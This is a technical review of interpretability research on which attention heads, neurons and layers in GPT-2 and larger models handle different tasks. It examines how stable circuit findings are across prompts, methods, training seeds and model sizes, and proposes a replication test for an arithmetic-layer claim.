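Activation patching needs a contrasting prompt, and a different contrast can produce a different circuit. Zhang and colleagues used paraphrases instead. For example, "The plan lasted from the year 1760 to the year 17" can become "The plan ran from the year 1760 until the year 17". They treated each attention head as one unit and each MLP as two, one for each of its weight matrices, which makes 168 units. The procedure has four steps:

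1. Take 100 prompts per task, with five paraphrases of each. For every paraphrase, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, which is how fast the model's error on the task changes with each weight. Average the five gradients, so that the effects of wording partly cancel out.
2. In each layer, find the main directions that the 100 averaged gradients share, keeping enough of them to account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. Do this separately for the heads and the MLP.
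3. Score each unit by multiplying two numbers: how closely the gradients in its part of the layer agree, and how much of the shared directions lies in that unit's own weights.
4. For each pair of tasks $s$ and $t$, measure how far the unit's directions coincide:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|U_s^{\top} U_t\|_F^2}{\min(\rho_s, \rho_t)}$$

The columns of $U_s$ are the unit's directions for task $s$, and $\rho_s$ is the number of directions. The overlap is 1 if one task's directions include all of the other's, and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. With one direction per task, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, so an angle of 45° gives 0.5.

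Zhang and colleagues call a unit universal if it is important and has high overlap across all the tasks. If the overlap is high only within a family of related tasks, they assign the unit to that family. They call a unit task-specific if it stands out for a single task.

Gradients alone can't show that the model relies on a unit, so they also intervened. They restricted the residual stream to the directions of a chosen set of units and measured the "lift", the change in the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. They then compared it with the lifts of random sets of the same size:

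$$z = \frac{\text{lift} - \text{mean lift of random sets}}{\text{standard deviation of those lifts}}$$

Elsewhere they describe the same test as an ablation, so it is unclear whether a lift measures what the units can contribute or what the model loses without them.

### Shared heads in the lowest layers

Nine heads qualified as universal, all in layers 0 to 2: L0H1, L0H9, L1H6, L1H7, L1H10, L1H11, L2H1, L2H7 and L2H9. Together they raise the score on every task, with z-scores of at least 2.8. Attention in layers 3 to 6 has no family or task label. The specialised heads are in layers 7 to 11 and include L9H1 and L10H7 for comparing numbers, and L9H6 and L9H9 for choosing a name.

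The table gives the lifts for six sets of units. Columns that cover several tasks show the range of lifts. An asterisk marks a z-score of at least 2 or at most -2.

| Units | Numbers | Verbs | Countries | Colours | Names | Professions | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 universal heads | 0.86 to 0.99* | 1.74 to 1.79* | 1.25 to 1.47* | 1.34* | 0.86* | 1.11* | 1.82 to 4.51* |
| 2 for numbers | 0.32 to 0.40* | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.13 to −0.05* | −0.30* | −0.50* | −0.08 | −0.06 to −0.02 |
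| 2 for verbs | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.53 to 0.80* | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.95 to 2.20* |
| 1 for countries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 to 0.82* | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.11* | −0.01 to 0.02 |
| L8H11, for capitals | 0.08 to 0.09* | 0.00 | 0.27 to 0.40* | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06* | 0.08 to 0.42* |
| 6 for names | −0.21 to −0.12 | −0.08 to −0.04 | −0.16 to −0.12 | −0.53* | 0.67* | −0.14 | −0.46 to −0.16 |

On every task, the universal heads have a larger lift than any of the specialised sets, though they are also the largest set.

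The z-scores for the two number heads are very large, 79.5 for years and 46.2 for prices, but the lifts are only 0.32 and 0.40. If random pairs of units have no effect on average, a z-score of 79.5 means that the lifts of those random pairs typically vary by only about 0.004. The z-scores are therefore strong evidence that these two heads differ from random ones, but not that they account for most of the model's performance on these tasks.

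### How specialised are the specialised heads?

According to the paper's text, the number heads have z-scores between −1 and 1 on the other ten tasks. Its table contradicts this, since four of those effects are significant. The largest, −0.50 on choosing a name, is greater in magnitude than the increase on either number task.

A likely reason is that L10H7 is not mainly a number head. It belongs to the circuit Wang and colleagues found for choosing a name, where it makes the right name less likely. L9H1 also helps GPT-2 Small continue a sequence of months, so it isn't limited to numbers either.

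The verb units have their largest lifts on pronouns. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 uses the same heads to link a verb to its subject and to link "he" or "she" to a person. The raw lifts exaggerate the advantage on pronouns, because one of the pronoun tasks also responds strongly to the universal heads. The verb units' lift is 49% and 52% of the universal heads' lift on the pronoun tasks, and 30% to 45% on the verb tasks, so the verb units are still at least as useful for pronouns as for verbs. Both kinds of task depend on a property of an earlier noun, which is number for verbs and gender for pronouns, so "grammar" may be the wrong name for what these units do.

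L8H11 has a similar problem. It is labeled "country-capital", but it raises one of the pronoun tasks by 0.42, slightly more than it raises the capitals task (0.40). It is also one of the seven heads that carry the start year in the greater-than circuit.

The unit for countries is the most convincing case of specialisation. It raises scores on both country tasks by 0.59 or more, and its only other significant effect is a drop of 0.11 on professions.

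### The unlabelled middle layers

Two very different tasks share attention heads in layers 5 and 6, although the map has no labels in layers 3 to 6. The greater-than circuit includes L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9, which Hanna and colleagues found by patching, a method that gives more direct evidence than a gradient. L5H5 and L6H9 are also induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit for names.

The method may explain the gap in the map. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare their ranking for the names task with the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Their top ten heads are all among the 26, a strong result for a method that needs no contrasting prompts. Lower in the ranking, the method misses induction heads and heads that detect repeated words, which patching-based methods find. Its average precision, which measures how high the known heads rank, is 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89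 for those methods. The map is therefore more reliable for late heads than for middle ones.

The labels also depend on the cutoffs. In a sensitivity test with only two task families, the default cutoffs labelled 30 of the 168 units universal, assigned 64 to number comparison and 60 to verbs, and left 14 mixed and none task-specific. Lowering the cutoff for universal units by 20% changed 36 labels. Changing any other cutoff by 20% changed at most three.

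Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 Small. In Pythia, the universal heads are mainly in layers 9 and 10, and layers 0 to 4 have no labels. The nine universal units also no longer help reliably. They raise one pronoun task by 0.96, while a random set of 22 units raises it by 2.12. The researchers attribute this partly to noisier gradients and partly to differences in design and training. The pattern in GPT-2 Small, with shared heads in earlier layers and specialised heads in later ones, may therefore not apply to similar models.

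### A division by stage

Layers could also divide the work by stage. In a division by subject, sums and poems depend on different layers. In a division by stage, every prompt goes through the same steps in the same order, whatever it is about. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose four such stages:

| Stage | Where | What happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
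| Detokenization | First layers | The model combines nearby tokens into words and names | Attention is mostly local, and removing the first layer is disastrous |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | It works out properties of the text | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the answer |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Many components "vote" for possible next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and are most common at a relative depth of about 0.85 |
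| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | It removes leftover information and settles the probabilities | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

GPT-2 might use the same layers for "47 + 83 =" and "The mother behind the cars". In the second stage, it might detect that the first prompt is an addition and that the second has a singular subject. In the third stage, it would raise the probability of numbers after the first prompt and verbs after the second.

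Lad and colleagues arrived at the stages by deleting each layer in turn, and separately swapping each pair of neighbouring layers, in all four sizes of GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They ran the altered models on a million tokens of varied text and checked how often the most probable next token stayed the same.

Changing the first layer ruined the predictions, but after most other changes the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. Swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's mostly intact. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, and because each GPT-2 layer has fewer parameters.

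If neighbouring layers can change places with little effect, their work probably overlaps. This counts against a strict division of subjects between layers, but it doesn't rule out a single layer that matters for a rare task. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and deleting layer 8 makes every such answer wrong. Agreement with the original model would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in these results. Deleting each layer and scoring sums, syllogisms and code separately would be a much better test.

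The evidence for the stages themselves is mostly observational. Lad and colleagues call it tentative and note that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that some kinds of token may go through them differently. In every model they tested, a probe that distinguishes the senses of a word in context does best around the middle layers, which fits the second stage.

The stages may also explain the four-layer map of GPT-2 Medium. Layers 8 and 10, at relative depths of 0.35 and 0.43, would fall in the feature engineering stage. Layers 21 and 22, at 0.91 and 0.96, come after the point where token-promoting neurons are most common. Amplification might help with sums by strengthening information about the numbers, and with poetry or code by directly favouring certain tokens. The best layer would then depend on which stage limits the model's performance on a given prompt.

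A model could work in stages and still have heads specialised for different subjects. Zhang and colleagues found GPT-2 Small's specialised heads in the upper layers, where a model working in stages would be choosing between tokens. Tasks with different answers plausibly need different heads to make that choice. The stages and the locations of the heads don't match perfectly, because Lad and colleagues found the same four stages in larger Pythia models, while Pythia-160M has no universal heads in its lowest layers.

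### Reading the task from each layer

If a layer treats different tasks differently, a probe should be able to identify the type of prompt from that layer's activations. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, trained probes to distinguish between sentiment, addition and factual-question prompts. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each prompt and tested every layer of DistilGPT-2, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium.

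In GPT-2 Small, accuracy rises steadily with depth. In GPT-2 Medium, most of the rise comes in the second half of the layers, and accuracy peaks at almost 90% in the final layers. DistilGPT-2, which has six layers, is most accurate around layers 5 and 6. Raja and Vats conclude that models gradually separate tasks as information moves through the layers, and that larger models do this better.

Their results for the final layer alone don't support the second claim. Average accuracy is 67% in DistilGPT-2, 60% in GPT-2 Small and 73% in GPT-2 Medium, so the smallest model, DistilGPT-2, beats GPT-2 Small. The researchers also don't explain why GPT-2 Medium scores 73% at its final layer in one test and close to 90% in its final layers in the other. Each figure is an average over ten runs, but the runs differ only in how the researchers split the prompts into training and test sets.

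A probe for task type can also succeed by detecting vocabulary alone. Addition prompts contain digits and sentiment prompts contain words of praise or criticism, so a classifier could tell them apart by counting words, without using GPT-2 at all. Prompts that share the same vocabulary but pose different tasks would be more informative, but even if the probe succeeded at every layer, that would not show that different layers handle different tasks.

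### When two tasks share a circuit

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the attention heads that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In one, the model chooses a name. In the other, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to pick one item from a list and copy it, although the sentences look quite different.

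In path patching experiments, both tasks used much the same circuit. Heads such as L6H4 and L9H3 detect a repeated word, and later heads, including L15H14 and L16H15, copy a name or a colour to the output. Of the 32 most important heads for either task, 25 (78%) are important for both.

The two tasks rely on different heads in the middle. For names, three "inhibition" heads (L12H3, L13H4 and L13H13) steer the copying heads away from the wrong name. For colours, three other heads (L11H6, L11H7 and L12H15) direct the copying heads to the object the question is about. The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all three colours and make the answer slightly worse.

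Merullo and colleagues then made the three inhibition heads behave as they do for names, by forcing them to attend to the two wrong colours. They did the same with L19H1, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. This effect on the copying heads is better evidence than the gain in accuracy, because the intervention, like the sentiment test at layer 21, required knowing the right answer.

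Two of these heads also appear in the syllogism circuit of GPT-2 Medium, where L15H14 helps carry the answer to the end of the prompt and L19H1 suppresses the repeated term. The name, colour and syllogism tasks therefore share some of the heads that copy one item and suppress another. If we studied only syllogisms, these heads would look like part of a circuit for logic.

This can be reconciled with the 12-task comparison, where the six units for names lower the score on colours by 0.53. Three of those six are inhibition heads, which Merullo and colleagues also found to work against the right colour. They also used a different model, GPT-2 Medium, because GPT-2 Small does poorly on colours.

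Not every pair of tasks overlaps this much. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for names and for comparing years share heads L0H1, L5H5 and L6H9, but most of their heads differ. Merullo and colleagues slightly overstate this difference when they write that the two circuits have essentially no heads in common.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers addition and Boolean logic, which the 12-task comparison lacks, though in newer models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3). For each of six tasks, the researchers identified a circuit, made up of the heads and MLPs that were important on at least half of the prompts, and then removed it. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. For Boolean logic, removing the circuit did little more damage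 than removing random components.

Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from prompt to prompt. The neurons that recurred across a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and whole MLPs. If this also holds for GPT-2, a whole layer is too large to assign to one subject, and a few neurons chosen from a handful of sums may not matter for the next sum.

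The overlap between circuits also depends heavily on the method used to find them. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical), two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one method applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. If two studies used different methods, comparing a grammar circuit from one with a logic circuit from the other can therefore make the tasks look more different than they are.

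*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that similar tasks, such as retrieving different kinds of facts, share many of the heads it examines, while unrelated tasks often use different ones. A head that serves several tasks may also produce a different output for each.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested the effect of the task by keeping the facts in a prompt the same and changing only the question. Their prompts state which arrows exist between three points, A, B and C, then ask either whether a path leads from A through B to C or whether an arrow leads directly from A to C. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, they slightly changed the output of one attention head and measured the response of a later head. The response was more than twice as strong for the direct-arrow question as for the path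 question. At another head, the response changed direction between the two questions.

In two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett kept the written question the same but edited an early activation so that the models answered about a different arrow. The same later heads then responded mainly to that arrow. Neither experiment used GPT-2, but the effect of GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads similarly depends on the task, since they help with names and slightly hurt with colours.

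## Do the attributions hold across prompts, training runs and model sizes?

Akhtar and colleagues warned that their layer assignments varied somewhat between runs. "Run" could mean several things, and each kind of repeat tests something different:

| What changes | What a stable result would mean | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt, weights and settings) | Very little, because GPT-2's forward pass has no randomness | Not informative |
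| The examples | The result doesn't depend on a few lucky sums | Researchers who measure how much circuits vary |
| The wording | The result is about the task and not one template | The same researchers, with conflicting results |
| The attribution method or its settings | The result comes from the model and not the method | The same researchers |
| The training seed | The result is about GPT-2's design and training data, not one set of weights | Researchers who compare retrained models, mostly without a specific task |
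| The size or family of the model | The result is about language models more generally | Researchers who remove layers from larger models |

Akhtar and colleagues ran their sentiment test with three seeds, which changed only the examples. The most direct way to check whether their arithmetic result holds across training runs would be to repeat their search for the arithmetic layer on retrained copies of GPT-2 Medium, but nobody seems to have done this.

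### New examples of the same task

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit changes when the data change. They used EAP-IG, a gradient-based method that estimates how much each connection between components (an edge) matters and keeps the most important ones. To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common:

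$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

For the task of choosing the right name, EAP-IG keeps about 20 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges. Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets, and found a circuit for each. The average overlap was 0.67, equivalent to two 20-edge circuits sharing 16 edges. The overlap was 0.88 with freshly generated prompts and 0.89, or about 19 shared edges, with paraphrases.

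Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than rewording them did. Sampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts each time and repeats others. The resampled datasets are therefore less varied, which may explain part of the gap. For matching a verb to its subject, the overlap in GPT-2 Small was a perfect 1.00, but that circuit had only one edge.

The importance of an edge also varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly, by intervening on one edge at a time, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces this noise tenfold, but the small differences in score that remain still change which edges pass the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit.

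Some of the noise comes from how EAP-IG combines its gradients. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replaced its formula with another, called conductance. Both move the input from the contrasting prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. With $a^k$ for an activation at step $k$ and $g^k$ for the gradient of the score there, the two formulas are

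$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in one step, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the next, where the gradient is 0. The score rises by about 0.9. Integrated gradients multiplies the total rise, 1.0, by the average gradient, 0.5, and gives 0.5. Conductance weights each gradient by how far the activation moved at that step, and gives 0.9. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits based on conductance overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

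Wu and colleagues also explain why a good circuit can score very badly on a single prompt. The usual score, where 0 is perfect, divides the circuit's error by the full model's response to the change of prompt, so it becomes very large when that response is close to zero. On one prompt, the score was 20.

### New wording

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 Small. The prompts followed several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. The circuits for prompts about names and years also differed between templates. In one case, the researchers patched a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another prompt, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

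This seems to contradict the overlap of 0.89 for paraphrases, but the two results may be compatible because Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before choosing the edges. If each of their datasets contained a similar mix of wordings, the average would be stable even if no single prompt used exactly that circuit. They also did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, where GPT-2 Small showed a clear split. Averaging over paraphrases, as in the 12-task comparison, could hide such a split.

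Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since there is no end to the possible templates. This is less of a problem for attributing tasks to layers, because two circuits could share no edges and still depend on the same layers. For example, an edge from L9H6 to the output and an edge from L9H9 to the output count as different edges, but both start in layer 9. To find out whether a layer assignment holds when a prompt is reworded, researchers would have to measure each layer's effect under each wording.

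### New settings for the method

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. The table compares four variants on the names task in GPT-2 Small. The reference is the median circuit, which has 20 edges. The number of shared edges is calculated from the reported overlap.

| How the method estimates importance | Edges in circuit | Shared with reference | Overlap | Answers that differ from the full model's |
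|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 11% |
| Average of the gradients on the two prompts | 19 | 16 | 0.70 | 11% |
| One gradient | 12 | 9 | 0.39 | 10% |
| Integrated gradients, varying the activations | 5 | 1 | 0.04 | 10% |

The last circuit shares only one edge with the first but has an equally good error score, so we can't use the score to determine which circuit the model uses. Since 5 edges do as well as 20, the model may not depend much on most of these edges.

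The researchers varied several settings at once for the year-comparison task and produced 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them. The most frequent edge connects the MLP of layer 10 to the output (92%), followed by the edge from the MLP of layer 9 to that of layer 10 (89%). Both fit the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found by path patching.

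The attention heads are less consistent. The edge from L9H1 to the output, which had a strong direct effect in the path-patching experiments, appears in 52% of the circuits. The edge from L9H9, which is not in the path-patching circuit, appears in 84%. The evidence is therefore stronger for the role of the late MLPs than for that of the attention heads.

### Retraining GPT-2 from new seeds

A claim about GPT-2 as a design, and not only about the copy that OpenAI released, should hold when someone trains the model again from different random weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five such copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium. They looked for neurons in different copies that are active on the same text:

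1. Run every copy on 100 million tokens of varied text and record the activations of all MLP neurons.
2. For neuron $i$ in copy $a$, compute its correlation $\rho_{ij}$ with every neuron $j$ in another copy $m$, and keep the highest.
3. Replace the neurons in each layer of $m$ with random mixtures of them, and find the highest correlation $\bar\rho_{ij}$ again.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first, and average over the four other copies:

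$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{a,m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{a,m}\Big)$$

The subtraction matters because GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, so even a neuron with no true counterpart will match one of them fairly well. If random mixtures of neurons match just as well, the match isn't evidence of a true counterpart.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5, a cutoff they admit has no principled basis. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. In GPT-2 Small, 4.2% did. The universal neurons fall into families that tend to occur at particular depths:

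| What the neurons do | Where they are |
|---|---|
| Respond to one word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Respond to a token's position in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Respond to the previous token | Most often layers 4–6 |
| Respond to grammatical features, such as negation or plurals | Throughout the model |
| Make a set of related tokens more likely | Increasingly common after the halfway point |
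| Make a set of related tokens less likely | The very end |

The last two rows describe a trend across all neurons in GPT-2 Medium, not only the universal ones, and the trend was similar in all five copies. A neuron's best match in another copy also tended to be at a similar depth. So the copies divide some general work between layers in the same way, even though almost 99% of their neurons have no close counterpart.

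A simple case shows how that can happen. Suppose that a layer must keep track of $k$ independent quantities. In one copy each neuron follows one quantity, and in another each neuron follows an equal mixture of all $k$. The best correlation between neurons in the two copies is then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

This is 0.71 for two quantities and 0.25 for 16. The matrix $W_{proj}$, which combines the neurons into the layer's output, can undo the mixing, so both layers may write the same information into the residual stream. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would find no match, but removing either layer would do the same damage. (The nonlinear function inside a real MLP makes this less tidy.)

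By the same reasoning, layer 8 could matter for sums in every training run of GPT-2 Medium even if the 15 neurons that Akhtar and colleagues amplified appear in only one. But Gurnee and colleagues found their depth pattern for broad functions such as promoting tokens, and did not test sums.

Attention heads in the middle of the model are the least reproducible across training runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of GPT-2 Small and 50 copies of each of many smaller models. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts. In an 8-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 near the bottom to about 0.70 in the least stable layer. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way up.

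Part of this dip may come from the matching. Heads in early and late layers resemble one another, so almost any of them will be a decent match. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers are the most distinctive. When the researchers let heads match across layers, most still matched at the same depth, though middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers. The residual stream was also more stable than the heads that write to it. If this applies to GPT-2 Medium, "around layer 10" would be a safer claim than "layer 10", and a claim about one head in that layer would be riskier than either.

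Even a very simple attention head can form in different layers in different training runs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads appeared at almost the same point in training in every copy, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Trott looked only at attention, so these heads may not do the same job in every copy.

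The most extensive set of retrained models has little to say about location. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia. Probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, gave similar results across seeds. But each probe used a weighted sum of all the layers,

$$h = \sum_{l} \alpha_l\, h^{(l)}$$

so a property could move from one layer to another between seeds without changing the probe's accuracy. Two of the ten copies of the largest model were outliers whose performance dropped suddenly during training. A researcher with only one copy of a model can't tell whether it is typical.

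### Larger models and other families

Akhtar and colleagues found the best arithmetic layer at or near the bottom of GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. These models can't do many sums, so larger models give a better idea of where arithmetic happens in models that can do it.

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, disabled one layer at a time in the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B and the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, then tested the models on school word problems and harder mathematics. Accuracy fell most when they disabled layer 23 in Qwen and layer 15 or 18 in Llama. The largest drops were 60% to 80%, compared with only 10% to 30% on trivia questions.

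The same layers were critical in four versions of each model: the original, and versions with extra training by instruction tuning, by imitating a stronger model, or by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that later training mostly doesn't change which layers are critical. It doesn't show whether pretraining with a different random seed would, because all four versions come from the same pretrained weights.

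Word problems require reading and planning as well as arithmetic, so Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, also used bare prompts such as "Question: What is (7 + 5) - 6? Answer:" and checked only the first token of the answer. Across 200 problems, performance dropped substantially when they removed layers near the middle of Llama, roughly the same layers as for word problems. Those layers must contribute to the arithmetic itself, or at least to something it needs.

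The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found to add numbers, months and hours are also in Llama's layer 18. Two quite different methods have thus identified the same layer of the same model, whereas no two studies of arithmetic in GPT-2 have agreed in this way.

Qwen's layer 23 is less specific. When Shrestha and colleagues removed it, the model also made many more errors in matching brackets in code. It could still summarise text, so the removal did not impair the model generally. Arithmetic and code syntax therefore share a critical layer in Qwen, while in the map of GPT-2 Medium they are 14 layers apart.

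Removing a single layer can miss components that have backups. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, dealt with this in Mixtral 8x7B, a 32-layer model in which each layer has eight alternative MLPs, called experts. They estimated each expert's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over many combinations $S$ of other experts:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_S\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

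Here $v(S)$ is the model's accuracy when only the experts in $S$ are active. If either of two experts can perform a task alone, the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

Mixtral relied heavily on its middle layers to add, subtract and multiply large numbers, and relied on its first and last layers to name capital cities. The same experts mattered for every task in layers 0 to 5 (relative depths of 0 to 0.16), while different subjects used different experts in later layers. The 12-task comparison in GPT-2 Small found a similar split, with the shared heads at relative depths of 0 to 0.18. Dixit and colleagues measured only Mixtral's experts, so their results leave out attention.

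| Model | Method | Layers most important for arithmetic | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Amplification | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Small | Amplification | 1 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Amplification | 8 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removal | 15 and 18 | 0.48 and 0.58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Shapley values | Middle layers | Around 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Removal | 23 | 0.85 |

Amplification and removal measure different things, so the top half of the table isn't directly comparable with the bottom half. But the critical layers of Llama and Qwen are far apart, even though the models are similar in size and were tested in the same way. A layer's relative depth in one model is therefore a poor guide to where arithmetic happens in another.

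### A replication for GPT-2 Medium

The claim about layer 8 would be fairly cheap to test properly. One possible design is:

1. Use OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium and the five retrained copies that Gurnee and colleagues studied.
2. Write 1,000 sums in 20 wordings, some with digits and some with number words. Use half the wordings to choose neurons and the other half for testing. Do the same for logic, poetry and code.
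3. In every layer of every copy, choose 15 neurons afresh from the 4,096 inside the MLP. Neuron numbers mean nothing across copies, so there is no point in reusing a list.
4. Fix the multiplier in advance, for example at 1.5, to avoid picking the best of many settings.
5. Score each sum by the logit of the right answer minus the average logit of nearby wrong ones. For 47 + 83, these could be 120, 129 and 131. Making all numbers more likely then earns no credit.
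6. Repeat the test with 20 random sets of 15 neurons from the same layer.

The selected neurons are unusually active on sums, so multiplying them by 1.5 adds a longer vector to the residual stream than multiplying random neurons by 1.5 would. That extra length alone could give the selected neurons a larger effect, so the multiplier for each random set should make the added vectors equally long on average.

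For each layer $l$, the result is the effect of the selected neurons minus the average effect of the random ones:

$$G(l) = \Delta_{\text{selected}}(l) - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{r=1}^{20}\Delta_{\text{random},\,r}(l)$$

With 500 test sums, 24 layers and 21 sets of neurons, this takes 252,000 short forward passes per subject and copy.

The researchers should publish $G(l)$ for all 24 layers, not just the top-ranked one. To get intervals, they could resample the wordings, and the sums within each wording, 1,000 times, recomputing the whole curve each time. This would also show how often each layer ranks first. They should plot the six copies separately, since six are too few to estimate precisely how much the seed matters.

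They could check the choice of neurons in the same way. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest counting a circuit as stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 redrawn datasets is above 0.8. Two sets of 15 neurons exceed that threshold only if they share at least 14.

The researchers could reasonably decide in advance to require that layer 8 come first for sums in at least three of the five retrained copies. If all 24 layers were equally likely to come first, this would happen about once in 1,500 tries. Accepting layers 7 and 9 as well would raise the chance to about one in 60. But some layers may respond strongly to any amplification, so the researchers should also amplify the arithmetic neurons while the model handles logic, poetry and code. If layer 8 comes first for those subjects too, it is sensitive to amplification in general rather than specific to arithmetic. If each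 copy has a clear peak for sums but at a different layer, "layer 8 does arithmetic" would be true only of the weights OpenAI released.

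## Does a large effect at a layer show that the computation happens there?

Not by itself, as a toy model with three layers can show. Layer A copies a number to the position where the model answers. Layer B turns that number into a logit of 2 for the right answer, against a logit of 0 for the only rival. Layer C gets the number by another route and supplies a logit of 1.5, but only if B's contribution is missing. If $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of A's and B's outputs, both normally 1, the logit of the right answer is

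$$z = 2ab + c, \qquad c = 1.5 \text{ if } ab = 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

| Change to the model | Logit | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 |
| Double A's output | 4 | 0.98 |
| Double B's output | 4 | 0.98 |
| Remove B | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Remove C | 2 | 0.88 |
| Remove B and C | 0 | 0.50 |

Only B turns the number into an answer, but doubling A's strength helps as much as doubling B's, because the formula contains only the product of the two. Amplification, the method used to pick out layer 8 of GPT-2 Medium, therefore can't distinguish A from B. Ablation can't either, since removing A leaves B without input. Ablation also makes B look unimportant, because C makes up for most of the loss when B is removed. C looks useless too, because removing it alone changes nothing.

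### Compensation after ablation

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

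In the toy model, removing B takes away a direct effect of 2 but lowers the logit by only 0.5, so self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, including GPT-2, mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token.

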